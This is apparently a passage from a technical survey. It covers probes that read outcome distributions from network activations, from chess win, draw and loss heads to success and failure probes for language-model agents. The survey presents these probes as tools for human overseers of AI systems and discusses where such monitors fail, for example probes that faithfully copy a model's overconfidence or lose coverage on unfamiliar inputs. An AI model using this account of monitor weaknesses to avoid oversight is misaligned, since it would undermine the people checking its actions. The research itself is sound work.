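The developers have to repeat the fit as the program changes. For the September 2026 update, Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records a fit to 109 million positions from 2.05 million games. After the update, Stockfish displays an advantage of 0.78 on the old scale as 1.00. At an evaluation of 0.0, with a typical amount of material on the board, the new formula gives a 98.7% chance of a draw.

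This formula produces a draw probability from a single value, but only an average one. Its inputs are the evaluation and the amount of material, so it can't distinguish a lively position from a dead one if both have an evaluation of 0.0 and the same material. It would have given a very high draw probability in both game 53 and game 71.

### Rescaling an estimate for other players

In 2023, Leela's developers added a way to adapt WDL estimates to players of a given strength. The software describes each estimate by two numbers, an advantage μ and a spread s, which satisfy

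W = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − μ)/s))

L = 1 / (1 + e^((1 + μ)/s))

The remaining probability goes to a draw. At μ = 1 the player wins half of the games, whatever the spread s. Weaker players make more mistakes, so the software increases s for them and leaves μ unchanged.

To find the right factor, it compares draw rates in the starting position, which it treats as balanced. With μ = 0 and a draw rate r, the formulas give s = 1/ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). For recent strong networks r is about 58%, so s = 0.755. If the players to be simulated draw 30% of games from the starting position, s = 1.615, which is 2.14 times as large.

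Suppose the network gives a position a 50% chance of a win, 45% of a draw and 5% of a loss. These figures correspond to μ = 1 and s = 0.68. Multiplying s by 2.14 raises it to 1.45, and the formulas then give 50% wins, 30% draws and 20% losses. The risk of losing quadruples, and the expected score drops from 0.725 to 0.649.

Users can enter a rating instead of a draw rate. They can also enter the difference between the two players' ratings, which shifts μ in favour of the stronger player. In *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, Sadler gives the example of a 2700-rated player against a 2300-rated one, and notes that the same rating difference has a larger effect at lower ratings. The reference draw rate depends on the network, and was 63% for Sadler's.

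The rescaling doesn't weaken the search. The Leela Chess Zero project warns that the program will still find combinations that the simulated players would miss, so its estimate may assume a win that they wouldn't find. Like any recalibration, the rescaling also can't recover distinctions that the network has lost.

### Checking estimates against game results

Checking a win, draw and loss estimate requires games that were not used for training or fitting and that were played by the kind of players the estimate describes. Each of the three probabilities needs its own calibration check, because an estimate can give the right average score but the wrong number of draws. If Leela's raw estimates were compared with human games, the result would depend as much on how closely the humans play like Leela as on the network's accuracy.

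The number of games matters more than the number of positions, because all positions from a game share one result. Stockfish's 2026 fit used about 53 positions from each game. Taking one position per game avoids counting the same result repeatedly. If the head predicts a 5% risk of losing, the researcher needs about 1,900 games with that prediction to measure the true rate to within roughly one percentage point.

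Overall agreement could still hide errors that cancel out. Stockfish's formula almost certainly gives the right draw rate across all positions with an evaluation of 0.0, because the developers fitted it to such positions. But its estimate could be too low for blocked positions and too high for open ones. A WDL head takes the whole board as input and could in principle get both right, so the comparison should check groups such as blocked and open positions separately. The log score on the same games would show whether the head's extra distinctions improve its forecasts.

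### Checking against perfect play

Endgame tablebases list the result under perfect play of every chess position with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to test Leela's choice of moves in endings with three and four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake if it gave away a win or turned a draw into a loss. A longer version with the same title (Haque, 2021) adds a sample of 830,716 positions with a queen and rook against a queen. The table shows the share of positions in which a strong network made a mistake without search and after searches of 400 and 1,600 steps.

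| Search steps | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0092% | 0.2306% | 1.8573% |
| 400 | 0% | 0.0034% | 0.0857% |
| 1,600 | 0% | 0.0004% | 0.0278% |

In the five-piece ending, the network without search made mistakes more often in drawn positions (5.2%) than in won ones (1.1%).

These figures concern moves, and Haque and colleagues left the accuracy of the value estimates to future work. A network with poor value estimates can still choose well if it ranks the moves correctly. Some of their examples do include the values, however. In an ending with a pawn against a rook, the network gave a value of 0.914 to a move that only draws and 0.850 to a move that wins. Since the draw probability can't exceed 1 − |v|, the network gave at most an 8.6% probability of a draw after the drawing move. The search preferred that move until it had run for about 12,000 steps.

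A high estimated chance of winning in a theoretically drawn position can be correct, because the opponent may fail to find the defence. This is unlikely to explain such an estimate in most four-piece endings. After 400 search steps, Leela errs in only about one position in 29,000, so games between two copies should nearly always end with the tablebase result, and a calibrated head should give that result almost all of the probability. Researchers could test this by running the head on every position in a tablebase. For the hardest positions, where the remaining mistakes probably cluster, they would need to play out games before concluding that an estimate is wrong.

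### A forced win rated as a loss

Sandmann and colleagues describe a puzzle in which the player to move can force checkmate in two moves, starting with a capture by the queen. The WDL head gives this player a 1.4% chance of winning, 2.6% of drawing and 96.0% of losing. After that capture, the same head gives a 99.8% chance of winning.

The 96% is most likely an error, whether it describes a player who follows the network's policy alone or one who also uses search, as the players in the training games do. The policy gives the winning capture a probability of only 5.8%, but a player who chose moves with the policy's probabilities would win about 6% of the time even if every other move lost, which is well above the estimated 1.4%. The estimate is even further off for a player who uses search. In a set of 8,648 similar puzzles, Leela's training search devoted an average of 93.1% of its steps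 to the correct move, so a player with that search would usually find the win.

In each of these 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer of the network favours the right move but the final output doesn't. On average, the head estimates the player's chance of winning at 21.6% before the right move and 75.6% after it. In 97.0% of cases, it also rates the position after the right move above the one after the network's preferred move. Sandmann and colleagues chose the puzzles because the network fails on them, so these averages are weak evidence about ordinary positions. Still, the results suggest that an overseer should apply the head to the position after each possible action instead of relying on its estimate of the current position.

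The researchers also compared the two kinds of reading with each other, which requires no finished games. If the estimates are consistent, the estimate for a position equals the average of the estimates after each possible move, weighted by how likely the player is to choose that move. The table gives the averages for the 8,648 puzzles and for 23,601 puzzles that the network solves.

| Puzzles | Reading | Win | Draw | Loss |
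|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved | Current position | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% |
| Unsolved | Average after one move | 23.0% | 36.0% | 41.1% |
| Solved | Current position | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% |
| Solved | Average after one move | 70.4% | 13.6% | 16.0% |

In both sets, the direct reading gives more probability to a draw. The head may give more probability to a draw when the network can't predict who will win. If so, some of that probability reflects the network's uncertainty rather than the chance of a draw. However, the weights came from the policy without search, and the head learned from games played with search, so part of the gap could come from differences in how the two play.

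### Distributions over points and over evaluations

Go has a more detailed result than chess because the winner finishes ahead by a number of points. KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, learns to estimate the probability of every possible final margin. The chance of winning depends on the spread of these margins as well as their average. If the margin follows a bell curve with an average lead of 5 points, the player wins about 95% of games when the standard deviation is 3 points, but only about 60% when it is 20.

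KataGo's training combines the log score of the final margin with a penalty based on cumulative probabilities. For each possible margin, the penalty takes the predicted probability of finishing below it, subtracts 1 if the game did finish below it and 0 otherwise, and squares the difference. These squares are then added up. If the network puts all its probability on one margin, the penalty is 1 when that margin is one point off and 70 when it is 70 points off. The log score alone would treat both errors the same.

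The margins also depend on the players' objectives. A program that maximizes only its chance of winning will give up points to make a lead safer, so its games end with smaller margins than the positions would allow. KataGo's search also gives some weight to points, which reduces this effect. According to the project's documentation, the standard deviation of the margin reported after a search is much too high, although it is still useful for comparing positions. The search pools predicted margins from good and bad moves, which adds variation that a player who avoids the bad moves won't experience. KataGo also predicts the error of its own estimates, which a later section covers.

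A network can output a distribution over winning chances that doesn't measure how much game results vary. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict Stockfish's evaluations of chess moves. They converted each evaluation to a win percentage with the Lichess formula and divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins. For a given move, the network outputs a probability for each bin.

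The spread of this output shows how unsure the network is of Stockfish's evaluation, not of the game's result. Suppose Stockfish evaluates two moves at exactly 0.0, one leading to a dead draw and the other to a position that either side may win. The formula gives 50% in both cases, so a perfect predictor would put all its probability in the same bin for both moves. If the network instead divides its probability between 20% and 80%, it may have failed to work out whether a combination succeeds. More computation could settle that question without making the game more predictable.

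### A proposed probe for the chance of a draw

A network with a single value output can't report a draw probability, and its training gives it no direct reason to keep one in its hidden layers. But it needs to recognise pawn structures and the balance of material to estimate the average result, and the same features affect the chance of a draw. A probe could test how much of the information survives. The following experiment is a proposal:

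1. Take one of Leela's networks from before the change to WDL heads and let it play a large number of games against itself with fixed search settings. Select one position from each game and label it with the result.
2. Set aside a fifth of the games. On the rest, fit a formula like Stockfish's, which predicts the three results from the network's value and the amount of material.
3. Train a linear probe to predict the three results from the same two inputs plus the activations of a hidden layer. Repeat this for several layers.
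4. Train the same kind of probe on the raw board and on the activations of an untrained network.
5. Compare the log scores of all these predictors on the games set aside.

The formula in step 2 is the important baseline because strong players draw most balanced positions, so a probe could predict draws fairly well just by reading how close the value is to zero. An experimenter should therefore also take positions with nearly the same value and measure how often the probe ranks one from a drawn game above one from a game that wasn't drawn.

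A probe could improve on predictions made from the expected score alone by enough to detect. Suppose that half of the positions with an expected score of 0.557 lead to 395 wins, 324 draws and 281 losses per thousand games, and the other half to 114 wins, 886 draws and no losses. A predictor given only the expected score does best by predicting the averages, 25.45%, 60.5% and 14.05%, for a log score of 0.93. A probe that could distinguish the two kinds of position would lower the log score to 0.72.

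Step 4 includes an untrained network because, as in the slot-machine tasks, a probe could compute the answer itself. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used this control when decoding future moves from Leela's activations. Probes on the trained network had low accuracy at identifying the destination of a move seven moves ahead, but they still did better than probes on a random network.

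A clear advantage for the trained network would show that it had learned features that help predict draws. It wouldn't show that the network combines these features into a probability of a draw, or that the agent uses such a probability, since the agent's search receives only the single value.

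## Training a probe for the spread of a language model's numerical forecasts

The probe proposed for Leela would need to find probabilities for only three results. A language model that forecasts a number has far more possibilities to weigh, and no single output lists their probabilities. The model writes the number one token at a time, so its probability of forecasting 12.5 is a product:

P("12.5") = P("1") × P("2" after "1") × P("." after "12") × P("5" after "12.") × P(end after "12.5")

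The first token of a forecast reveals little on its own, because a number that begins with 1 may turn out to be 1.5 or 15,000. Researchers therefore usually sample many forecasts for the same input and measure how much they vary. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Auto-Regression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained a probe to predict the result of this sampling from the model's activations before it writes the first digit.

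### The procedure

Their main experiments used Llama-2-7B, an open language model with 32 layers. The model reads a series of 3 to 40 numbers and continues it with the next one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate series from seven kinds of function, including sine waves and pure noise, and add varying amounts of noise. Piskorz and colleagues made four datasets of roughly 18,000 to 60,000 series, in which the model's typical forecasts stay below 1, 10, 1,000 and 10,000.
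2. Run the model once on each series and save the activations at the last input token from the last eight layers. Each layer supplies 4,096 numbers, which makes 32,768 in total.
3. Let the model write the next number 100 times.
4. Train the probe to predict seven quantiles of these 100 forecasts from the saved activations, using the pinball loss as QR-DQN does.

The quantiles are at 2.5%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% and 97.5%. The outermost pair should enclose 95% of the model's forecasts, the next pair 90%, and the innermost pair 50%.

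### Predicting the order of magnitude first

A probe that predicts the numbers directly learns mostly from the large ones. A 10% error on 5,000 gives a squared error of 250,000, while a 10% error on 0.05 gives 0.000025, so the first error counts ten billion times as much. With the pinball loss, it still counts 100,000 times as much. Predicting the logarithm removes this imbalance, but an error of 0.1 in the base-10 logarithm changes the number by about 26%, and zero and negative numbers have no logarithm.

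Piskorz and colleagues instead split each number y into an exponent m and a scaled value r:

m = ⌊log₁₀ |y|⌋ and y = r × 10ᵐ

The number 347 is 3.47 × 10², so m is 2 and r is 3.47. One part of the "magnitude-factorised" probe gives a probability to each exponent m, and another estimates r for each exponent. The prediction is the average of the resulting numbers for the three most likely exponents, weighted by their probabilities. If the correct answer is 104, for example, the probe might give 60% to m = 2 with r = 1.05 and 40% to m = 1 with r = 9.8. The candidates are then 105 and 98, and the prediction is 0.6 × 105 + 0.4 × 98 = 102.2. Splitting the probability between two exponents has little effect on this prediction because the candidates are close together.

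Even on the dataset with the narrowest range, the split reduced the squared error for the median to 0.0058, compared with 0.0100 for an ordinary network of similar size and 0.0101 for one that used logarithms. A probe may therefore fail because of its design rather than because the activations lack the information.

### Coverage of the model's own forecasts

Piskorz and colleagues tested the intervals on series held out from training. The table shows the share of Llama-2-7B's sampled forecasts that fell inside each predicted interval.

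| Range of the data | 50% interval | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 52.0% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| Up to 10 | 52.7% | 91.3% | 96.1% |
| Up to 1,000 | 51.4% | 90.7% | 95.7% |
| Up to 10,000 | 48.2% | 90.5% | 95.4% |

The method also worked on other models. Coverage of the 90% interval was 90.4% to 91.8% for Llama-3-8B and 87.3% to 89.3% for the smaller Phi-3.5-mini.

The probe distinguishes confident forecasts from uncertain ones, since its predicted distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles tracked the distance in the samples. Coverage alone would not show this, because it is an average over many series, and a probe could achieve good coverage with intervals that are too wide for some series and too narrow for others. The probe is much less accurate at the ends of the distribution. On the data up to 1, its average error was 0.05 for the median but 0.58 for the 2.5%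 quantile. The outer quantiles are therefore less reliable than the coverage figures suggest, which matters to an overseer interested in rare outcomes.

The probe's estimate of the mean forecast also predicted the true next value in the series almost as well as averaging all 100 samples, with a squared error of 0.0562 compared with 0.0555. Averaging fewer than about 20 to 25 samples did worse than the probe. This comparison covers only the mean, so it doesn't show how many samples would be needed to match the accuracy of the predicted quantiles. On one H100 graphics processor, running the model on the input and then probing for one statistic took 0.034 seconds, while a single sampled forecast took 1.59 seconds and a batch of 100 took 3.28 seconds.

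### Loss of coverage on unfamiliar series

The next test used about 45,000 real time series from 31 datasets, covering subjects such as births and airline passengers. Piskorz and colleagues trained probes on three kinds of data and measured how many of Llama's forecasts fell inside the 90% interval.

| Training data | Coverage of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Other series from the same 31 datasets | 88.5% |
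| Real series from different datasets | 82.1% |
| Synthetic series only | 67.7% |

With the synthetic probe, 32.3% of the model's forecasts fell outside an interval that should have missed only 10%. This error comes entirely from the probe, because the test compares the interval with Llama's own forecasts. An overseer who trusted the interval would think the model more certain than it is, or certain of the wrong number.

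Piskorz and colleagues suspect that differences in scale cause most of the problem. The forecasts for real series ranged from about 10⁻³ to 10¹³, whereas the synthetic data stopped at 10,000. By default, the probe's list of exponents ends at the largest scale in its training data, so the probe has no suitable exponent for a forecast in the billions. An engineer could detect such cases by checking the size of the input numbers, but would need new samples from the model to confirm that the probe works on them.

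### A faithful probe for an overconfident model

All the coverage figures above compare the probe with the model's outputs rather than with real outcomes. In terms of the Tiger problem, the probe's target is the output distribution. Because the output here is a forecast, its distribution is a more natural guide to what the model expects than an agent's probabilities over actions would be. But a probe that recovers the forecast perfectly will also reproduce its mistakes.

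Suppose a model's forecasts for some quantity follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so its 90% interval runs from about 84 to 116. Over many similar cases the true values also average 100, but their standard deviation is 19.5, so only 60% of them fall inside that interval. A probe for the 90% interval will learn 84 to 116 if it is trained on the model's samples and 68 to 132 if it is trained on the true values.

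The table compares the two probes. Its last two columns give the average interval score, a proper score for which lower is better. The score is the width of a 90% interval plus 20 times any distance by which the value falls outside it.

| Labels used in training | Model's forecasts inside | True values inside | Score on model's forecasts | Score on true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's forecasts | 90% | 60% | 41 | 120 |
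| True values | 99.9% | 90% | 64 | 80 |

Each probe is more accurate on the kind of label it was trained on. For example, values below 75 occur 10% of the time, but the first probe correctly shows that the model gives them a probability of 0.6%. If such values are dangerous, an overseer needs the second probe to predict the danger and the first to check whether the model's forecasts account for it. Comparing the two probes reveals the model's overconfidence.

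Real models can be this overconfident. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the year's shortfall in silver supply. The models could first search a collection of older news articles. The intervals contained the true value 61.5% of the time for DeepSeek v3.2 and 79.1% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer lay between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when it exceeded 100,000. The models stated these intervals in words, and sampling their forecasts repeatedly might give a different spread.

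In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used real outcomes, labelled yes or no, to train a probe to predict whether a language model's forecasts of news events would come true. The average gap between probability and observed frequency was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. The two were almost equally good at ranking correct forecasts above incorrect ones (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758). The probe's advantage was therefore in calibration, and fitting a curve to the stated confidence might have improved that too.

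Samples can also fail to reflect uncertainty that is present in the activations. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maths question for which a small model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer, even though its activations lie near a direction associated with uncertainty. A probe trained on the spread of the answers would learn to classify this case as certain.

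### Noise in the sampled labels

One hundred samples give a much better estimate of the middle of a distribution than of its ends. On average, five samples fall below the true 5% quantile, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. A forecast that the model makes 1% of the time has a 37% chance of not appearing in the samples at all. Training the probe averages out some of this noise across similar series.

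Piskorz and colleagues drew samples in a way that can exclude unlikely outcomes, and drawing more samples would not correct this bias. At each step, they sampled only from the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach 95% of the probability. If the model gives a first digit of 1 a probability of 96% and a first digit of 9 a probability of 4%, every sample will begin with 1. A probe trained on these samples can't learn about the 9, which might be the outcome an overseer most needs to know about. Sampling from the full distribution would avoid this.

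In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of label noise on a related task, predicting how many tokens a model will write. Their probe reads the last layer's activations at the end of the prompt. In six examples, the longest of the repeated responses was two to four times the median length. They trained one probe on the median length of 16 responses to each prompt and another on the length of a single response, then tested both against medians of 16. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the average error was 60.7 tokens with median labels and 66.2 with single-response labels. For Llama-3-8B, the errors were 45.8 and 48.1 tokens.

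A third version learned from a histogram of all 16 lengths and had the lowest average error on both models, 56.8 and 44.3 tokens. Wang and colleagues left it out of the single-response test because, they said, one length can't form a distribution. But a probe can learn a distribution from single results if it sees enough similar cases, as Leela's WDL head does from one result per game. Wang and colleagues also scored only the median of the predicted distribution, so their results don't show whether its spread was right.

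With a fixed budget for generating labels, sampling more responses per prompt means using fewer prompts. For Qwen on long documents, three responses to each of about 1,263 prompts gave a lower error (57.8 tokens) than one response to each of 3,789 prompts (65.4 tokens). On maths problems, one response per prompt worked best.

*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) approaches the same task differently, using a probe that predicts only the centre and width of a heavy-tailed curve. The researchers chose the curve's general shape by fitting the lengths of 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The curve gives every quantile, including those too extreme to estimate from the samples. However, it has a single peak, so it can't represent a model that will either refuse in a sentence or write several pages.

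### From one forecast to the consequences of an action

Piskorz and colleagues' probe is a nonlinear network with 512 hidden units. As in the slot-machine tasks, the probe might compute the answer itself, here by estimating how noisy the series is. Their simple baselines, such as repeating the last value, test only point predictions. A later section covers controls for probes that compute the answer themselves.

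The probe also reads the model just before it writes a number, but many current models reason at length first. When Sarfati and colleagues made a forecasting model answer without reasoning, a single pass through the network gave almost the same distribution over answers as repeated sampling (r = 0.982). When the model reasoned first, it put more probability on the leading answer for about two thirds of the questions. A distribution read before the reasoning is therefore often wider than the model's final one.

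Piskorz and colleagues predicted only the next number in a series and left longer forecasts to future work. *SGA* (2026) addresses uncertainty over several steps in time-series foundation models, which learn from large collections of numerical series rather than text. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) warns that conclusions about such forecasts can depend on how one combines the steps. For example, if intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes cover 98% at the first step and 82% at the last, the average is 90%, which hides both errors. Even when the intervals are correct at every step, the risk over the whole period also depends on whether the misses tend to happen together. An overseer who wants to know whether a quantity will ever cross a safety limit therefore needs a distribution over whole paths.

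Llama's actions do not affect the next number in these series. Response length is more like the consequence of an action, because the model's own behaviour determines it. To adapt the method to an agent that is about to run a command, one could ask the agent 100 times how many files the command will delete, then train a probe to predict the spread of its answers. The magnitude-factorised design suits such counts because they range over many orders of magnitude. But the agent might form this forecast only when asked, and choose its commands without it.

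## Training a probe for a language model's chance of success

When a task can only succeed or fail, the outcome distribution reduces to a single probability. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to estimate such a probability, which they called P(IK), for "probability that I know". They tested whether a model could predict which questions it would answer correctly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to tasks that take many steps. In 2024, Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers disagree in meaning. Later probes predict directly whether an answer will be right, and in 2026 several groups applied such probes to agents.

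To calculate semantic entropy, researchers sample many answers to a question and group those that mean the same. If a share p_i of the answers has meaning i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Twenty answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, even if the model words them differently. If ten mean one thing and ten another, the entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Entropy doesn't measure the chance of success, because it is also 0 when the model gives the same wrong answer 20 times.

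### Predicting success before the first output token

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes to predict how often a model solves a problem, using activations from before it writes anything. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to each problem and record the share that are correct. They drew 50 answers per problem from small models, but only five from GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that can reason at low, medium or high effort.
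2. Run the model on each problem and save the activations at the last few tokens of the prompt. These are formatting tokens that follow the question, so the model has already processed all of it.
3. Fit a linear probe for each combination of layer and token position. One kind of probe predicts the success rate. Another, fitted by logistic regression, predicts whether a particular answer will be right.
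4. Pick the combination that works best on a fifth of the training problems, which the probes haven't seen, and evaluate it once on the test problems.
5. Train simple predictors that use only the length of the problem or weighted counts of its words, and compare them with the probe.

One of their datasets contains about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics contest. Each problem has a difficulty score based on the contestants' results, so the researchers could also train probes to predict difficulty for humans. The table shows the rank correlation between predictions and true values on the test problems.

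| Target | Predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS, low | GPT-OSS, medium | GPT-OSS, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty | Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty | Word counts | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty | Length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Model's success rate | Linear probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
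| Model's success rate | Word counts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Model's success rate | Length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The probes beat both simple predictors on both targets. Surprisingly, they predict how hard problems are for students much better than how hard they are for the model itself. Noisy labels may explain some of this for GPT-OSS, because its success rate on each problem was estimated from only five answers. If its true success rate on a problem is 80%, all five answers will be correct about a third of the time, and three or fewer will be correct about a quarter of the time. But the Qwen models had 50 answers per problem, and the correlation between the probes' predictions and those models' success rates was still only 0.64.

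At every level of reasoning, the probe for GPT-OSS's own success predicted its failures better than scores for how hard people find a task. The probe would therefore give an overseer a better estimate of the model's risk of failure than those scores would.

### Why longer reasoning makes success harder to predict

Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the most common of five answers would be right. For GPT-OSS, the linear probe's average AUROC across three sets of maths problems fell as the model reasoned longer, even though the model's accuracy rose.

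| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

One likely reason is that the probe reads the activations before the reasoning starts. The more the model then writes, the more the result depends on steps taken after that point. The remaining failures may also be harder to predict, because longer reasoning solves some of the recognisably hard problems. The word counts support this second explanation, because their AUROC fell by 0.10 even though they don't depend on the model's activations. At least part of the decline therefore comes from the failures themselves rather than from how the network represents them.

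Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the activations still contain the information, but in a form that a linear probe can no longer read. The nonlinear probe's 0.76 at high effort fits this idea. But the nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one at medium effort, and its correlation with the success rate on the contest problems dropped to 0.11 at high effort.

The size of the decline is also uncertain. One of the three problem sets, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems, and GPT-OSS at high effort solved 93.3% of them, so the AUROC for that set depends on how the probe scored two failures. The decline is probably real, because the correlation on nearly 3,000 contest problems also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40.

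The length of a model's reasoning can't replace a probe, because GPT-OSS wrote longer reasoning on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

### A perfect ranking with bad probabilities

Most studies of success probes report AUROC, here the share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher score (a tie counts as half). Suppose a probe makes these four forecasts:

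| Task | Forecast chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | Success |
| B | 0.98 | Success |
| C | 0.97 | Failure |
| D | 0.96 | Failure |

The success has the higher score in all four pairs (A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D), so the AUROC is a perfect 1.0. But the average forecast is 97.5%, and only half the tasks succeed. If the same pattern held over thousands of tasks, an overseer who let the agent proceed whenever its forecast exceeded 95% would allow every failure. The forecasts' Brier score is 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

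A common measure of this problem is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups the forecasts into bins, usually ten, and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the actual success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin. All four forecasts fall in the top bin, so their ECE is 0.975 − 0.5 = 0.475.

Calibration also matters when an engineer compares the predictions of probes for different models. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to send each problem to the model with the highest value of p − λc, where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the model's cost and λ is the weight on cost. With λ = 0.2, a large model with p = 0.9 and c = 1 scores 0.70, and a small model with p = 0.8 and c = 0.2 scores 0.76, so the problem goes to the small model. If the small model's probe reported every probability 0.1 too low, its AUROC would be the same, but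 the small model would score 0.66 and the problem would go to the large model. With calibrated probes, the system matched the best single model's 92% accuracy on one benchmark at about 70% lower cost.

### Recalibration and changes in the tasks

Lugoloobi and colleagues calibrated their probes by Platt scaling, which passes each score through a curve with two parameters:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(as + b))), where s = ln(p/(1 − p))

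An engineer chooses a and b to get the best log score on problems the probe didn't train on. The probe's scores on its training problems would be misleading, because it fits those too well.

Suppose that the model solves 60% of the held-out problems with a forecast of 0.95 and 20% of those with a forecast of 0.80. Solving for the two parameters gives a = 1.15 and b = −2.98. The curve then turns a forecast of 0.90 into 0.39. It keeps the forecasts in the same order as long as a is positive, so the AUROC doesn't change.

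The curve is only correct for tasks like those used to fit it. If the agent moves to harder tasks and succeeds on only 30% of those with a forecast of 0.95, the curve will still convert that forecast to 60%. An engineer can fix this by fitting a new curve to outcomes from the new tasks. If the probe no longer ranks the tasks correctly, for example because it relied on features of maths problems that don't predict success on coding tasks, the engineer has to train a new probe instead.

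It is unclear how often this happens. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test whether a probe trained on maths works on code. In *You Only Think Once*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict when a vision-language model's reasoning will fail, so that the system can stop reasoning and answer directly. They fitted the probe and its threshold on one benchmark and applied both unchanged to five others. At each of three model sizes, their system had the highest average accuracy of the main methods they compared. On one of the new benchmarks, however, it scored 56.2% with the middle-sized model, compared with 59.3% for a vote among eight direct answers. All six benchmarks test visual reasoning, and the accuracy figures don't show whether the probe's probabilities stayed calibrated.

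### From answers to actions

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 120 papers and concluded that researchers had developed methods for language-model uncertainty almost entirely for answers to single questions. It is an open question whether a probe trained on questions would still work when the same model acts. The agent probes described below all learned from the agents' own episodes.

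Predicting whether an episode will succeed also differs from predicting whether each step will. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and each step succeeds in 90% of episodes, so a forecast of 90% is calibrated at every step. If the errors are independent, 35% of episodes have no error, as with the ten risky actions in the first section. If all the errors occur in the same tenth of the episodes, 90% have no error. If every episode has exactly one error, no episode is error-free. Lin and colleagues found that errors in real episodes are related, so multiplying the step probabilities gives the wrong probability for the episode. A probe trained on the final result of each episode avoids this problem.

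Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained such probes for three small language models in two environments, the crafting game TextCraft and the simulated online shop WebShop. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe uses the activations at the end of the agent's action to estimate the chance that the episode will fail. The AUROC was already 0.86 after the first round for one model on TextCraft. It rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third for another model on WebShop.

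The system aborts an episode if the estimated risk exceeds that round's threshold. Any of the six checks can wrongly abort an episode that would have succeeded, and these errors add up. Two checks that each pass 98% of successful episodes might together pass anywhere from 96% to 98%, depending on whether they reject the same ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore searched 46,656 combinations of thresholds for the one that saved the most tokens while keeping a set share of successful episodes. When they aimed to keep 90%, the system saved between 24.7% and 60.2% of generated tokens. When they aimed to keep 95%, the largest saving was 45.0%. Scores based only on the agent's visible behaviour saved much less, in one case 9.9% of tokens compared with 41.6% for the activation probe.

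A guarantee about the share of successful episodes that survive requires a lot of data. If the true survival rate is ρ, the chance that n successful test episodes all survive is ρⁿ. Showing with 95% confidence that ρ is at least 99% requires 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or at least 299 successful episodes that all survive. The guarantee applies only to similar tasks. Ruan and colleagues say that the probe, thresholds and guarantee all need new labelled data when the tasks change, and they didn't test whether any of them transfer without it.

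Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, used probes to track a program's state while an agent edits it. They collected 22,714 episodes from two open models. Linear probes predicted, with an AUROC of up to 0.83, whether the current program passed its tests. Other probes predicted the program's state at later steps, and did better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. That range is less impressive than it sounds because a program keeps its label until the next edit. The median episode had 52 steps and only two edits, so the program was often unchanged 25 steps later.

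### Hard tasks and failing attempts

A high AUROC may show only that a probe can recognise hard tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example in which an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that assigns a 10% risk of failure to every attempt at the first task and 90% to every attempt at the second has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. But it doesn't distinguish successful attempts at a task from failed ones, so its AUROC within either task is 0.5.

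The usual pooled AUROC is a weighted average:

pooled = w × within-task + (1 − w) × between-task

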